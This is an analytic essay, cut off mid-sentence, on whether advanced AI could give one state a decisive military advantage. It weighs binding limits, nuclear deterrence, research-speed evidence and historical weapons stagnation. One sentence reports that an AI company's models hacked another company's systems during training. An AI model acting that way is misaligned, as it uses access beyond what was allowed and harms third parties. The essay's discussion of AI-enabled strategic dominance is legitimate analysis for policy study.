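# How far advanced AI could change military capabilities, and which limits would remain

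## What counts as a military capability and as a limit on it

Writers on war and technology disagree about how far advanced artificial intelligence could change what armed forces can do. Some expect weapons as revolutionary as the atomic bomb, while others expect faster planning and better drones in wars that would still look much like today's. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "capability", which people apply to things as different as a promising design, a prototype that flew well once, and a thousand missiles in service with crews and reserve stocks.

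The Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) is a ballistic missile that the US Army fires from a ground vehicle. Lockheed Martin builds it to replace an older missile, ATACMS. *Precision Strike Missile Flight Tested* (Dahlgren, 2019) reported that a prototype had flown 240 km. According to *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)*, from the yearly report of the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), the Army received its first four missiles in November 2023, and nearly a year later the office still lacked the data to judge their effectiveness. The United States owned about 90 when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. It fired 40 to 70 of them in the 39 days before a ceasefire, according to estimates from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cited in Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026).

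PrSM is a better missile than ATACMS, with a range of more than 500 km compared with about 300 km, but six years after its prototype flew, most long-range fire still came from older designs. CSIS's *Last Rounds* reports that the Navy fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks, a cruise missile in service since the 1980s, in those same 39 days. It puts the remaining stock of ATACMS at perhaps 800.

### Technology, capability and political result

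A technology is the knowledge of how to make something that works. A fielded force consists of weapons in useful numbers, trained operators (human or machine), supplies and a plan for their use. Military capability is what such a force can do against an opponent at a given time and place, not what a single weapon can do in a test.

Official definitions are similar. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 definition, reproduced in SEBoK's *Capability (glossary)*, requires users to express a capability in "non-equipment based operational terms". By that rule, the ability to stop a tank brigade from crossing a particular river on a given night is a capability, but ninety missiles are not. Teaching material from the US Army War College (2023) defines a force's effectiveness relative to a competitor's military.

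Because a military capability is measured against an opponent, it can grow or shrink while the weapon stays the same. In the Iran war, according to CSIS, American aircraft at first relied heavily on long-range missiles such as the JASSM, which cost $2.6 million each. Once they had destroyed enough of Iran's air defences, they could fly close and drop guided bombs, which cost less than $100,000 and deliver the same 1,000-pound payload. This greatly increased what the air force could do with the same bombs. A capability can also shrink because of countermeasures, which are anything an opponent does to reduce a weapon's effect. DOT&E has repeatedly urged the Army to test-fire PrSM missiles under jamming of satellite navigation, because a missile that hits its target on a range without jamming may miss it in a war.

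Achieving military aims is different from achieving a political result. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War* lists the four aims that Secretary of State Marco Rubio set out: destroying Iran's air force, its navy and its missile factories, and severely reducing its ability to launch missiles. It judges that the campaign achieved much of this but still calls the overall record "decidedly mixed". Before the strikes of June 2025, international inspectors estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. The New Indian Express' *The war that has not been won by anyone* notes that nobody outside Iran can now establish where that uranium is, and that Iran can still frighten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Both articles are commentaries on an unfinished war whose outcome may change. The older cases of Afghanistan and Iraq are firmer evidence. Weisiger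 (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, observes that a lack of military power was not what kept the United States from imposing its preferred governments on those countries.

### What the question supposes

Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including research and planning. The range extends to superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field. The question here is what such systems could change if they existed. Whether and when they will arrive is a separate dispute. Weisiger takes the same approach, examining only the consequences and declining to estimate the odds.

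Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, borrows a popular image of advanced AI as a nation of geniuses in a data center, able to do anything a person can do with a laptop and an internet connection. This assumes an enormous amount of thinking, but no rocket-motor plant, test range or harbour. The AI would have to acquire those, or persuade and direct the people who own them. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) makes the point about new technologies in general, which need infrastructure, investment and many rounds of failure as well as a good idea. A sufficiently able AI might also design better robots and factories, which would increase the physical means at its disposal. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly those means could grow.

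### Binding limits and headroom

A binding limit is the constraint that actually stops a capability from growing, so that relaxing any other constraint would not help. Take an invented missile that needs a motor, a seeker (the sensor that guides it to the target) and a slot on an assembly line. Suppliers can deliver 30 motors and 50 seekers a month, and the line can handle 80 missiles. Monthly output Q is the smallest of these numbers:

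Q = min(30, 50, 80) = 30

A second assembly line would not increase output. Doubling the number of motors would increase it to 50, but adding more motors after that would not help because the number of seekers would then be the limit.

In a real case from 2026, the U.S. Army asked for nearly $2 billion to buy Precision Strike Missiles (PrSMs) in fiscal 2027, compared with $546 million the year before (DefenseScoop, 2026). But according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, earlier orders already keep the PrSM line at its projected surge capacity, so the new money can't bring many more missiles until that capacity grows. CSIS writes that the wider missile shortage is also now a problem of time rather than money.

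Lavelle applies the same reasoning to AI in his Modern War Institute article. He argues that skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every step from battlefield observation to mass production, and that once machines supply it in abundance, laboratories, test ranges and factories will limit progress instead. The steps also follow one another, so their durations add up. CSIS estimates that about 52 months pass between the budget proposal for a batch of missiles and the delivery of the last one. That period begins after the missile has been designed, so using AI to design it faster would not shorten the wait.

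However, the formula treats motors, seekers and assembly as fixed requirements, and a clever designer may be able to change them. If motors are scarce, a design with a smaller motor or a different weapon might do the same job. Better planning, such as finding a second supplier or a faster test, could also cut the 52 months. For any binding limit, it's therefore worth asking how many ways around it exist and what each would require.

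Headroom is the gap between the best existing performance and the most that known physics allows. The speed of a radio message has almost no headroom, because radio waves already travel at the speed of light and need at least 33 milliseconds to cover 10,000 km. The headroom for a ground-launched missile's range depends on what is held fixed. The US Army's PrSM flies about 500 km and intercontinental missiles fly more than 10,000 km, but PrSM has to fit the Army's existing launchers, which limits its size and how much propellant it can hold. Estimates of headroom are therefore hard to compare unless it is clear what each one holds fixed.

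### The kinds of limit

Laws of nature set some limits outright. A warship's radar cannot see a low-flying missile beyond the horizon, because the Earth curves and the beam travels nearly straight. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which the radar can first see the missile is roughly

d ≈ 4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height)

The horizon hides a missile flying 5 m above the water from a ship's radar at 20 m until the missile is about 28 km away. A missile just below the speed of sound covers that distance in a minute and a half, however capable the ship's computer is. An aircraft carrying a radar at 9,000 m could see the same missile from about 400 km, so the horizon limits a fleet with aircraft overhead much less than a ship relying on its own radar.

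Missing information is a different obstacle. Suppose a convoy commander picks one of four roads at random. An enemy planner with no sensor on any of them will guess right one time in four, and a superintelligent planner would do no better. Weisiger argues that competent opponents in war make themselves unpredictable on purpose, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time. His example is the German attack on France in 1940, which succeeded but could have ended in encirclement if the Allied generals had understood it sooner. An AI might have found the best available plan, but that plan would still have been risky. Real commanders have habits, though, so their choices are less random than the convoy commander's, and an AI could well exploit patterns that people miss.

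Sometimes all the facts are known but the answer is hard to compute. A supply officer sending one truck to 20 outposts can choose among about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ sequences of stops. Good algorithms can find the shortest route for 20 outposts without trying every sequence, but no known method stays fast on every larger problem of this kind.

Time, materials and factories also limit military capability. Drones, for example, are cheap and their designs are widely available, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that mass-producing autonomous drones in the United States would require greatly expanding manufacturing and replacing Chinese components with substitutes that do not yet exist.

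Transport and supply determine whether finished weapons reach the fighting. The United States began the Iran war with more than 3,100 Tomahawks and fired about a third of them. CSIS estimates that this third may have been nearly everything within reach, because the ships that launch Tomahawks cannot yet reload at sea and have to return to port. The other two thousand missiles were elsewhere in the world and of no immediate use to those ships.

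Organisations and politics also limit capability, often less visibly. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* describes how missiles lose out in the Pentagon's budget. A ship or an aircraft is visibly in service for 30 years, while a missile is stored in a bunker and may never be used, so the services have tended to cut missiles first. Forces also have to learn how to use a new weapon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the aircraft carriers of the Second World War. The American and Japanese navies both had advanced ships and planes, and CSET credits the American advantage to new ways of organising and using them. That doesn't fully explain the advantage, since Japan massed six carriers for the attack on Pearl Harbor and American shipyards later built far more carriers than Japan could. But carriers did not change naval war until admirals stopped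 treating them as scouts for the battleships.

### Limits on any intelligence and limits on present people

The horizon and the thrown dice constrain any mind that works with the same equipment, while most of the other examples reflect only current engineering, budgets or laws. Ships cannot yet reload at sea, for instance, and a parliament can change a budget quickly. The two kinds of limit can look identical from the outside, as the range of American ground-launched missiles illustrates.

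Between the early 1990s and 2019 the US Army had no missile that could fly even 500 km, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. A graph of range against year would be flat over this period, and someone who didn't know about the treaty might take that for stagnation or for a sign that such missiles were close to what physics permits. The Army destroyed its Pershing II, which had flown about 1,800 km, and initially specified a range of 499 km for its Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) to stay legal. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and the missile it fired at Iran seven years later would have violated it, according to the Arms Control Association's *New U.S. Short-Range Missile Fired Against Iran* (2026).

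A flat line on a chart is therefore weak evidence of a physical limit until somebody has worked out what physics allows. It is also not evidence that gains would be easy. Even after the end of the treaty lifted a ban, the Army needed more than six years to get from a flying prototype to about 90 missiles.

### Deterrence by a second-strike force

Nuclear deterrence is a political limit that rests on physical facts, and the largest claims about AI and war depend on whether it holds. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines hidden at sea. A disarming first strike tries to destroy or disable an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. Destroying 98 of 100 warheads would be a great success by normal military standards, but the attacker could still lose two cities to the remaining warheads. Deterrence therefore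 requires only that the attacker cannot be confident of escaping retaliation. Weisiger rests deterrence on three conditions: a state can hide its nuclear weapons more easily than an enemy can find them, a nuclear missile is harder to stop than to fire, and even one warhead that gets through could do more damage than any government would accept. While these conditions hold, he finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike, with or without advanced AI. That would deny even a far superior power a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. However, his first two conditions describe the present state of sensors and defences, and those who expect AI to overturn deterrence expect it to do so by changing these conditions.

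## The argument that advanced AI will produce radically new weapons

The case for radical military change begins with research. If AI systems can do the work of scientists and engineers much faster than people can, weapons that would otherwise arrive late in this century might arrive within a few years. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will do decades of research in a few years.
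2. Research can reach weapons far better than today's.
3. The leading state can field those weapons before its rivals catch up or respond.
4. The new weapons would overcome existing deterrents, including second-strike nuclear forces.

If all four hold, the leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine". They contrast it with the "replacement doctrine", whose supporters also expect AI to take over much human work but don't expect it to let one state prevail over all the others.

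New weapons would give a decisive advantage only if all four premises hold. If AI speeds up research but physics leaves little room for better weapons, armies get modest improvements sooner than planned. If much better weapons are possible but rivals field them soon after the leader, war changes for everyone and nobody can dictate terms, much as happened with the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union tested four years after the United States. If the leader's new weapons defeat every tank, ship and aircraft but can't prevent a nuclear reply, the leader would win conventional wars but still not dare to invade a nuclear power. Each of the last two outcomes would be a very large military change, and neither needs all four premises.

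The conclusion is also less likely because it depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion a chance of about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). At 90% each, the figure is 66%. These numbers are illustrative, and belief in one premise affects belief in the others. An AI able to do a century of research in a decade would probably also be good at finding submarines and at hiding its owner's preparations, so someone convinced about research speed may reasonably give the other premises higher odds than a sceptic would.

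### What would count as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that Bostrom meant the ability to create a "singleton", a permanent world government with a single decision-making agency, and to use it to "dictate the future". Pimpale finds this definition too broad for judging particular cases and proposes a narrower one. Under it, an actor has the advantage if it can, on its own, keep improving its technology while stopping everyone else from developing anything stronger, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so.

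Pimpale includes willingness because a weapon can hardly be decisive if its owner would never use it. For example, for some years early in the Cold War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several senior officers urged a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Eisenhower balked at the number of deaths, saying that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

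### Faster research and better weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defends all four premises in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human, working day and night. He expects them to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, an army with horses and rifles would have modern tanks within a couple of years, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles a couple of years later, and stealth aircraft soon after.

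Other researchers reach similar figures for technology in general. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think a century's worth of progress in a decade "seems likely" if developers keep enlarging AI systems and nobody agrees to slow down (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The paper also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey measures the opinions of people who know AI well but may know much less about how long weapons take to develop.

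In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made the equivalent of a hundred years of progress at the old rate. The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and their value depends on being hard to find. Before the last of them first deployed, sensor science would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at that submarine's retirement. The paper uses the tenfold figure to show the scale of the problem, not as a forecast.

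Aschenbrenner is less definite about which weapons the research would produce. He mentions swarms of autonomous drones, hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's forces, and new weapons of mass destruction a thousand times as destructive as existing ones. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science but argues that "no godlike advances are necessary". His evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He attributes this to a 20- to 30-year lead in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and tank sights.

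The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of two or three decades can decide a conventional war, but it is weaker support for the rest of the argument. The coalition's weapons were already in service with trained crews, after decades of manufacturing and exercises, so the war can't show that a lead in research alone would be enough. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter the attack.

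Aschenbrenner describes a second route to dominance that depends on industrial growth rather than better weapons. If robots could build more robots and factories, the leading economy might grow by tens of percent a year and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The leader would still have to stay ahead long enough to build all this, and its rivals' deterrents would still have to fail.

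### How a lead of months could matter

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq. If AI improved very suddenly, he thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive". His examples for this case require little manufacturing: hacking that shuts down enemy forces, drone swarms small enough to build quickly but able to threaten every opposing leader, and engineered diseases.

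Whether a short lead matters depends largely on whether AI speeds up its own development. If two countries follow the same path six months apart and AI capability doubles every 12 months, the leader's AI is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. But if AI takes over AI research and each doubling takes half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5), the leader reaches 16 times its starting level after 22.5 months. The follower, where the leader was six months earlier, has reached only about 3.4 times that starting level. The leader's AI is now almost five times as capable as the follower's, although the lead is still six months.

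According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of the dominance doctrine expect even a small lead to become insurmountable because of this kind of feedback. That expectation would be weaker if a shortage of chips or electricity stopped the doublings from getting faster, or if the follower stole the leader's software. Aschenbrenner himself thinks China could easily do so with security as it stood in 2024. Pimpale expects AI built like today's language models to take months or years to get from human level to strong superintelligence. Several projects might then advance together, with none far ahead.

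Pruet and colleagues give a different reason why a modest lead in AI could have abrupt effects. In many military operations, a move looks attractive at first but turns out badly several decisions later. If one side's AI can reliably plan ten decisions ahead and the other's only eight, the first side can set traps that spring at the ninth. A small improvement in planning depth could therefore create new options. This works best where both sides can list the possible moves, which they often can't do in war.

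Jim Mitre of RAND gave the US Senate a more cautious version of the argument for a first-mover advantage. His testimony, Mitre (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. The first of the five problems is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that by itself gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a tool so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defences that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike" and leave the enemy unable to hit back with cyberattacks. The enemy could still reply with missiles. Mitre also told the senators that, historically, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than being first to discover it. If that remains true, the state that makes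 the breakthrough may not be the one that benefits most.

### Dominance with and without nuclear deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts while nuclear deterrence remained in place. The paper's candidate weapons for this level include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and advanced drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and could do as it liked with its rivals. The paper suggests this could come from sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and reveal submarines, AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

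Only the claim that AI could produce a strategic monopoly depends on the premise about deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI "might" or "could" produce one. Aschenbrenner goes further, arguing that superintelligence would likely make a disarming first strike possible. He also describes millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip behind enemy lines to find and sabotage nuclear weapons. These proposals are aimed at the first two of Weisiger's conditions for deterrence, which concern hiding nuclear weapons and stopping missiles.

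Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for a form of dominance that could stop short of this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his October 2024 essay, which calls for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". Amadori and colleagues quote another passage of the essay, in which he hopes that democracies could turn this superiority into a durable advantage and an "eternal 1991". Superiority of that kind would leave deterrence intact, since Russia kept its nuclear weapons after 1991 and no Western government tried to take them by force. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that by September 2026 Amodei was also asking the industry to support a slowdown in AI development.

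### The conditions in The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman name two conditions that must be met for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. Military capability must improve extremely fast or in a single leap, because if it improved gradually, other states could run their own projects and keep up. Superintelligence must also undermine existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman accept both conditions for the sake of argument and ask whether a state that believed they would be met should race to be first.

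Supporters of a race usually also assume that governments are rational and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman point out that such a government would have good reason to use sabotage, attacks on data centres or even a limited war to stop a rival's project before it succeeded. A state could race without serious risk of such a response only if its adversaries did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The first condition contradicts the assumption that governments understand superintelligence. The second is unlikely because the project would need enormous data centres. And if rivals are close enough to expect to win, the leader can't be sure of winning either.

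Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They expect any open bid for dominance through AI to provoke sabotage, and they call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. According to both papers, the weapons may be possible, but rivals probably would not wait while the leader built them. This depends on sabotage working, though, and a rival that noticed the danger late or feared escalation might hesitate.

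Pruet and colleagues argue that a trailing state has little reason to attack if AI's military benefits arrive gradually, since it would lose little by waiting. If the benefits would arrive suddenly, attacking early looks more attractive. Governments would have to act on what they expected, so a false belief that a decisive new weapon was coming could start a war as easily as a true one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage itself drives a dangerous race.

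### Evidence that AI can speed up research

The premise about research speed is the easiest of the four to compare with what AI systems do now. In September 2026 Anthropic published an "R&D Automation Index", which estimates how much of the company's AI research its Claude models do. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, it at least did large parts of the task under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

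IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company took about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels, so Anthropic was relying on its own product to evaluate that product.

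An outside review by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives some reason for caution. It examined an earlier Anthropic document, the risk report of February 2026, which relied partly on a survey about the use of the company's models. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its sample size and the framing of its questions. The later index uses work records, so these criticisms don't apply to it directly. METR also faulted the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it, so its doubts about Anthropic's evidence don't imply that progress is slow.

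According to Ghaffary, OpenAI, like Anthropic, is trying to automate its research and published an update on that work in early September 2026.

Test results also show rapid improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI models can reproduce a paper's findings from the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test 15 months later. R&D World reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a newer test of scientific research tasks, up from 24.7% for the previous version. Anthropic supplied those scores, and the newer model still failed nearly half the tasks.

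None of these figures measures how much sooner a finished result arrives. If AI leads a quarter of the work but the slowest steps still wait for people, the project may finish hardly any earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has happened at Anthropic, where Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. The rule behind this is Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of a project's duration s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

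speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If a hypothetical weapon project spent half its time on design and half on building and testing prototypes, making only the design work 100 times faster would finish the project about twice as fast. A century of progress in a decade would require a tenfold speed-up. However fast the AI thinks, that is possible only if it can speed up the work that now takes more than nine-tenths of research and development time. A capable AI might save some of that time by replacing tests with simulations, running many tests at once or avoiding designs that fail. But assigning more AI scientists to the same prototype would not make its tests run faster.

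AI research is an unusually favourable case because its experiments run on computers the company already controls, and software can often score the results. Pruet and colleagues observe that modern AI has solved one problem after another where people could measure success and supply enough data and computing power. A weapons designer, by contrast, may have to build a warhead or a torpedo to find out whether it works, and data on how it performs against a real enemy are scarce. Cyberweapons are the main exception because they are software. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

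Anthropic's figures don't measure weapons research, so they support the premise about research speed only indirectly. Faster AI research would produce better AI, which might then be good at designing weapons. Pruet and colleagues think the case that AI will substantially advance science is getting stronger every day, but they acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and that nobody can soundly project them into the future.

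### Fearon's objection to unlimited hypotheticals

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon objects to crediting AI with any ability that physics allows. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If people may argue this way, he says, they can imagine infinitely many threats and no protection against them, and the discussion can't help anyone choose a policy.

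Fearon illustrates this with an imaginary argument about nuclear weapons. His opponent suggests that AI could hack into the system that controls a country's missiles, and Fearon replies that the country could disconnect that system from outside networks. The opponent then suggests that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. Fearon has no answer to that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world. The opponent next suggests that AI could build a perfect missile defence, and Fearon replies that a threatened country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. He says only "That would really be something" when the opponent claims that AI would detect all the smuggling too.

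Fearon argues that someone who believed AI could give a government unlimited military power should try to destroy advanced AI research everywhere, by force if necessary, rather than join a race. Nobody could safely trust any government with such power, including their own. He proposes starting instead with what even a superintelligence could not do. It couldn't send a signal faster than light, predict a coin that a general tosses in private, or forecast a war years ahead. It also couldn't turn a design into a working force without factories and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. He admits that these bounds are loose, but concludes that a decisive wonder weapon is too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or a preventive attack.

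Fearon's objection is most convincing against people who won't say what the new weapon would be. It doesn't show that an unforeseen weapon is impossible. The defender in his hypothetical always learns of the threat before having to respond, but a real government might learn of a new weapon only when somebody used it. Some precautions, such as disconnecting control systems and keeping several means of delivery, would help against many unforeseen attacks, but the government might have no time to prepare a more specific defense.

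Pimpale argues that the earliest superintelligent systems will probably develop technologies that people have already thought of, because these are easier to reach than unknown ones. If so, the first dangerous weapons would be ones that people already expect within 20 to 50 years without advanced AI. An actor that wanted to dominate the world would also have reason to use the first method that worked, since waiting for a better one would give rivals time to catch up. His list of candidates includes disarming strikes on nuclear forces, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, cyberweapons and nanotechnology, with a final category for "unknown unknowns".

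His historical example is the atomic bomb, which H. G. Wells described in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, about 30 years before anyone built one. Wells knew that radium releases a great deal of energy as it decays, and he reasoned that releasing such energy much faster would make a terrible weapon, although he didn't know how to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford still dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

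One correct prediction is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since many other predicted weapons never arrived. Important discoveries have also come as surprises, and Pruet and colleagues mention quantum algorithms for breaking encryption, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and capable generative AI. Pimpale's reasoning is therefore more useful for the first years of superintelligence than for what might follow. If AI did a century of research in a decade, that early period would be short.

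## Has military technology stagnated?

The argument for radical change assumes that research leads to much better weapons. Eighty years of military research partly test this assumption, with mixed results. The F-35, the newest American fighter, has a lower top speed than the F-104, a fighter from the 1950s. But the F-35 is far harder to see on radar, and its bombs can reliably hit a particular building, which the F-104's could not. Whether military technology has stagnated therefore depends on what one measures, and the implications for AI depend on why some capabilities improved so little.

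### Three measures of stagnation

Technological stagnation is a long period in which each new generation of a class of weapon performs little better than the last, or takes much longer to develop. People also use the term when armed forces keep old designs in service for decades. These three patterns often occur together, but each can occur alone.

Development time can be a misleading measure of technological progress. The F-22, an American stealth fighter, took 24 years to develop, but its supporters claim it is about ten times as capable as other fighters of its time. Manufacturers quickly produced the mine-resistant trucks that the United States rushed to Iraq, but they used technology that had existed for years. The age of the Tomahawk missile's design is also a poor guide to how good the current version is, because its makers have replaced much of its electronics since the 1980s.

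### Alach's comparison of fighters, tanks and cruisers

*Slowing Military Change* (Alach, 2008) made the most direct case for stagnation. Alach, an analyst for the New Zealand Army, disputed a common view that military technology was changing faster than ever. He argued that his own time was one of "relative military stasis" compared with most of the previous 150 years.

Alach's main example compares the development of the F-22 with that of the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War. British officials approached the P-51's manufacturer in April 1940. The company had an airframe ready 117 days after deciding to build a new aircraft, and the P-51 flew its first missions in April 1942. The US Air Force set its first requirements for the F-22 in 1981 and declared the aircraft ready for operations in December 2005. Alach notes that at the F-22's pace, the P-51 would have arrived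 in 1964.

The table below gives his dates for these and five other American fighters, with their top speeds. Mach 2 is twice the speed of sound, or about 2,100 km/h at the heights where fighters fly fastest.

| Fighter | Work began | Entered service | Years | Top speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-26 | 1931 | 1933 | 2 | 377 |
| P-51 | 1940 | 1942 | 2 | 720 (1945 version) |
| F-104 | 1952 | 1956 | 4 | 2,125 |
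| F-4 | 1953 | 1961 | 8 | 2,415 |
| F-15 | 1965 | 1975 | 10 | 3,019 |
| F/A-18 | 1972 | 1982 | 10 | 2,190 |
| F-22 | 1981 | 2005 | 24 | about Mach 2 |

Fighters' top speed almost tripled in the 11 years to 1956. It rose by another 14% with the F-4 and 25% with the F-15, and then it fell. Alach sums up the trend as "it takes longer to get less", but his figures don't fully support this. He writes that the F-15 improved only slightly on earlier fighters in speed, range, ceiling and weapon load, yet he gives its range as 3,700 km, over three-quarters more than the F-4's 2,093 km. Speed and ceiling levelled off well before range did.

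The development times also depend on which start and end dates are used. The P-51 of April 1942 flew reconnaissance with a weaker engine than the one that later made it famous as a bomber escort. Measured from the request for proposals in 1986 to the formation of the first squadron in 2002, the F-22 still took 16 years, eight times as long as the P-51, so the choice of dates doesn't explain the gap.

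Soviet and Russian tanks show a different pattern. They took between one and five years to go from prototype to service, and Alach finds that this time did not lengthen between 1946 and 1993. But the gaps between new models grew. The T-64 prototype came five years after the T-62's, the T-72's five years after that, the T-80's nine years later and the T-90's 12 years after that. Later models also changed less than earlier ones had. The T-62 brought a more powerful type of gun and the T-64 a new kind of layered armour, but Alach calls all later Russian tanks the "children and grandchildren" of the T-64.

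For cruisers, he lists the main advances but doesn't measure development times. American cruisers received anti-aircraft missiles in 1958 and nuclear propulsion in 1961. The next large improvement came in 1983 with Aegis, a system of radar and computers that lets a ship defend itself against many attackers at once. Every major American surface warship built between then and 2008, except aircraft carriers, used Aegis.

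Alach claims that progress had slowed, not that it had stopped or that the slowdown was unique. He writes that the technology of land warfare hardly changed between 1700 and 1850, so the rapid progress of the early Cold War may have been the exception.

### Why progress slowed

Some readers would object that the P-51 was a wartime project and a much simpler machine. Alach answers that these facts explain the delay but don't make it less real. That is a fair reply if the question is whether progress slowed, but the reasons for the delay matter more than the delay itself for judging what AI could change.

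He gives three groups of causes. The first is the loss of a rival superpower. During the Cold War, each superpower built weapons to defeat the other's. The Soviet Union planned to overwhelm American carriers with missiles fired from dozens of bombers, so the United States developed Aegis to stop them. The Soviet Union then built a missile that flew very low at supersonic speed. When the Soviet Union collapsed, this pressure disappeared and budgets fell, which delayed the F-22.

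The second group concerns governments and money. From the 1960s the Pentagon added more studies, reviews and approvals, and Congress, the armed services and the manufacturers bargained over each project. Governments also became less willing to accept accidents like those of the F-104, which went from concept to service in four years but crashed so often that people called it the Widow Maker. Costs rose much faster than performance. Alach cites a rule of thumb that buyers can get 80% of the best available capability for 20% of the price. If that is right, the last fifth costs four times as much as the rest, and many buyers will sensibly do without it.

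The third group is technical. A system with more parts has more ways to go wrong, because any two parts may interfere with each other. The number of pairs among n parts is

pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

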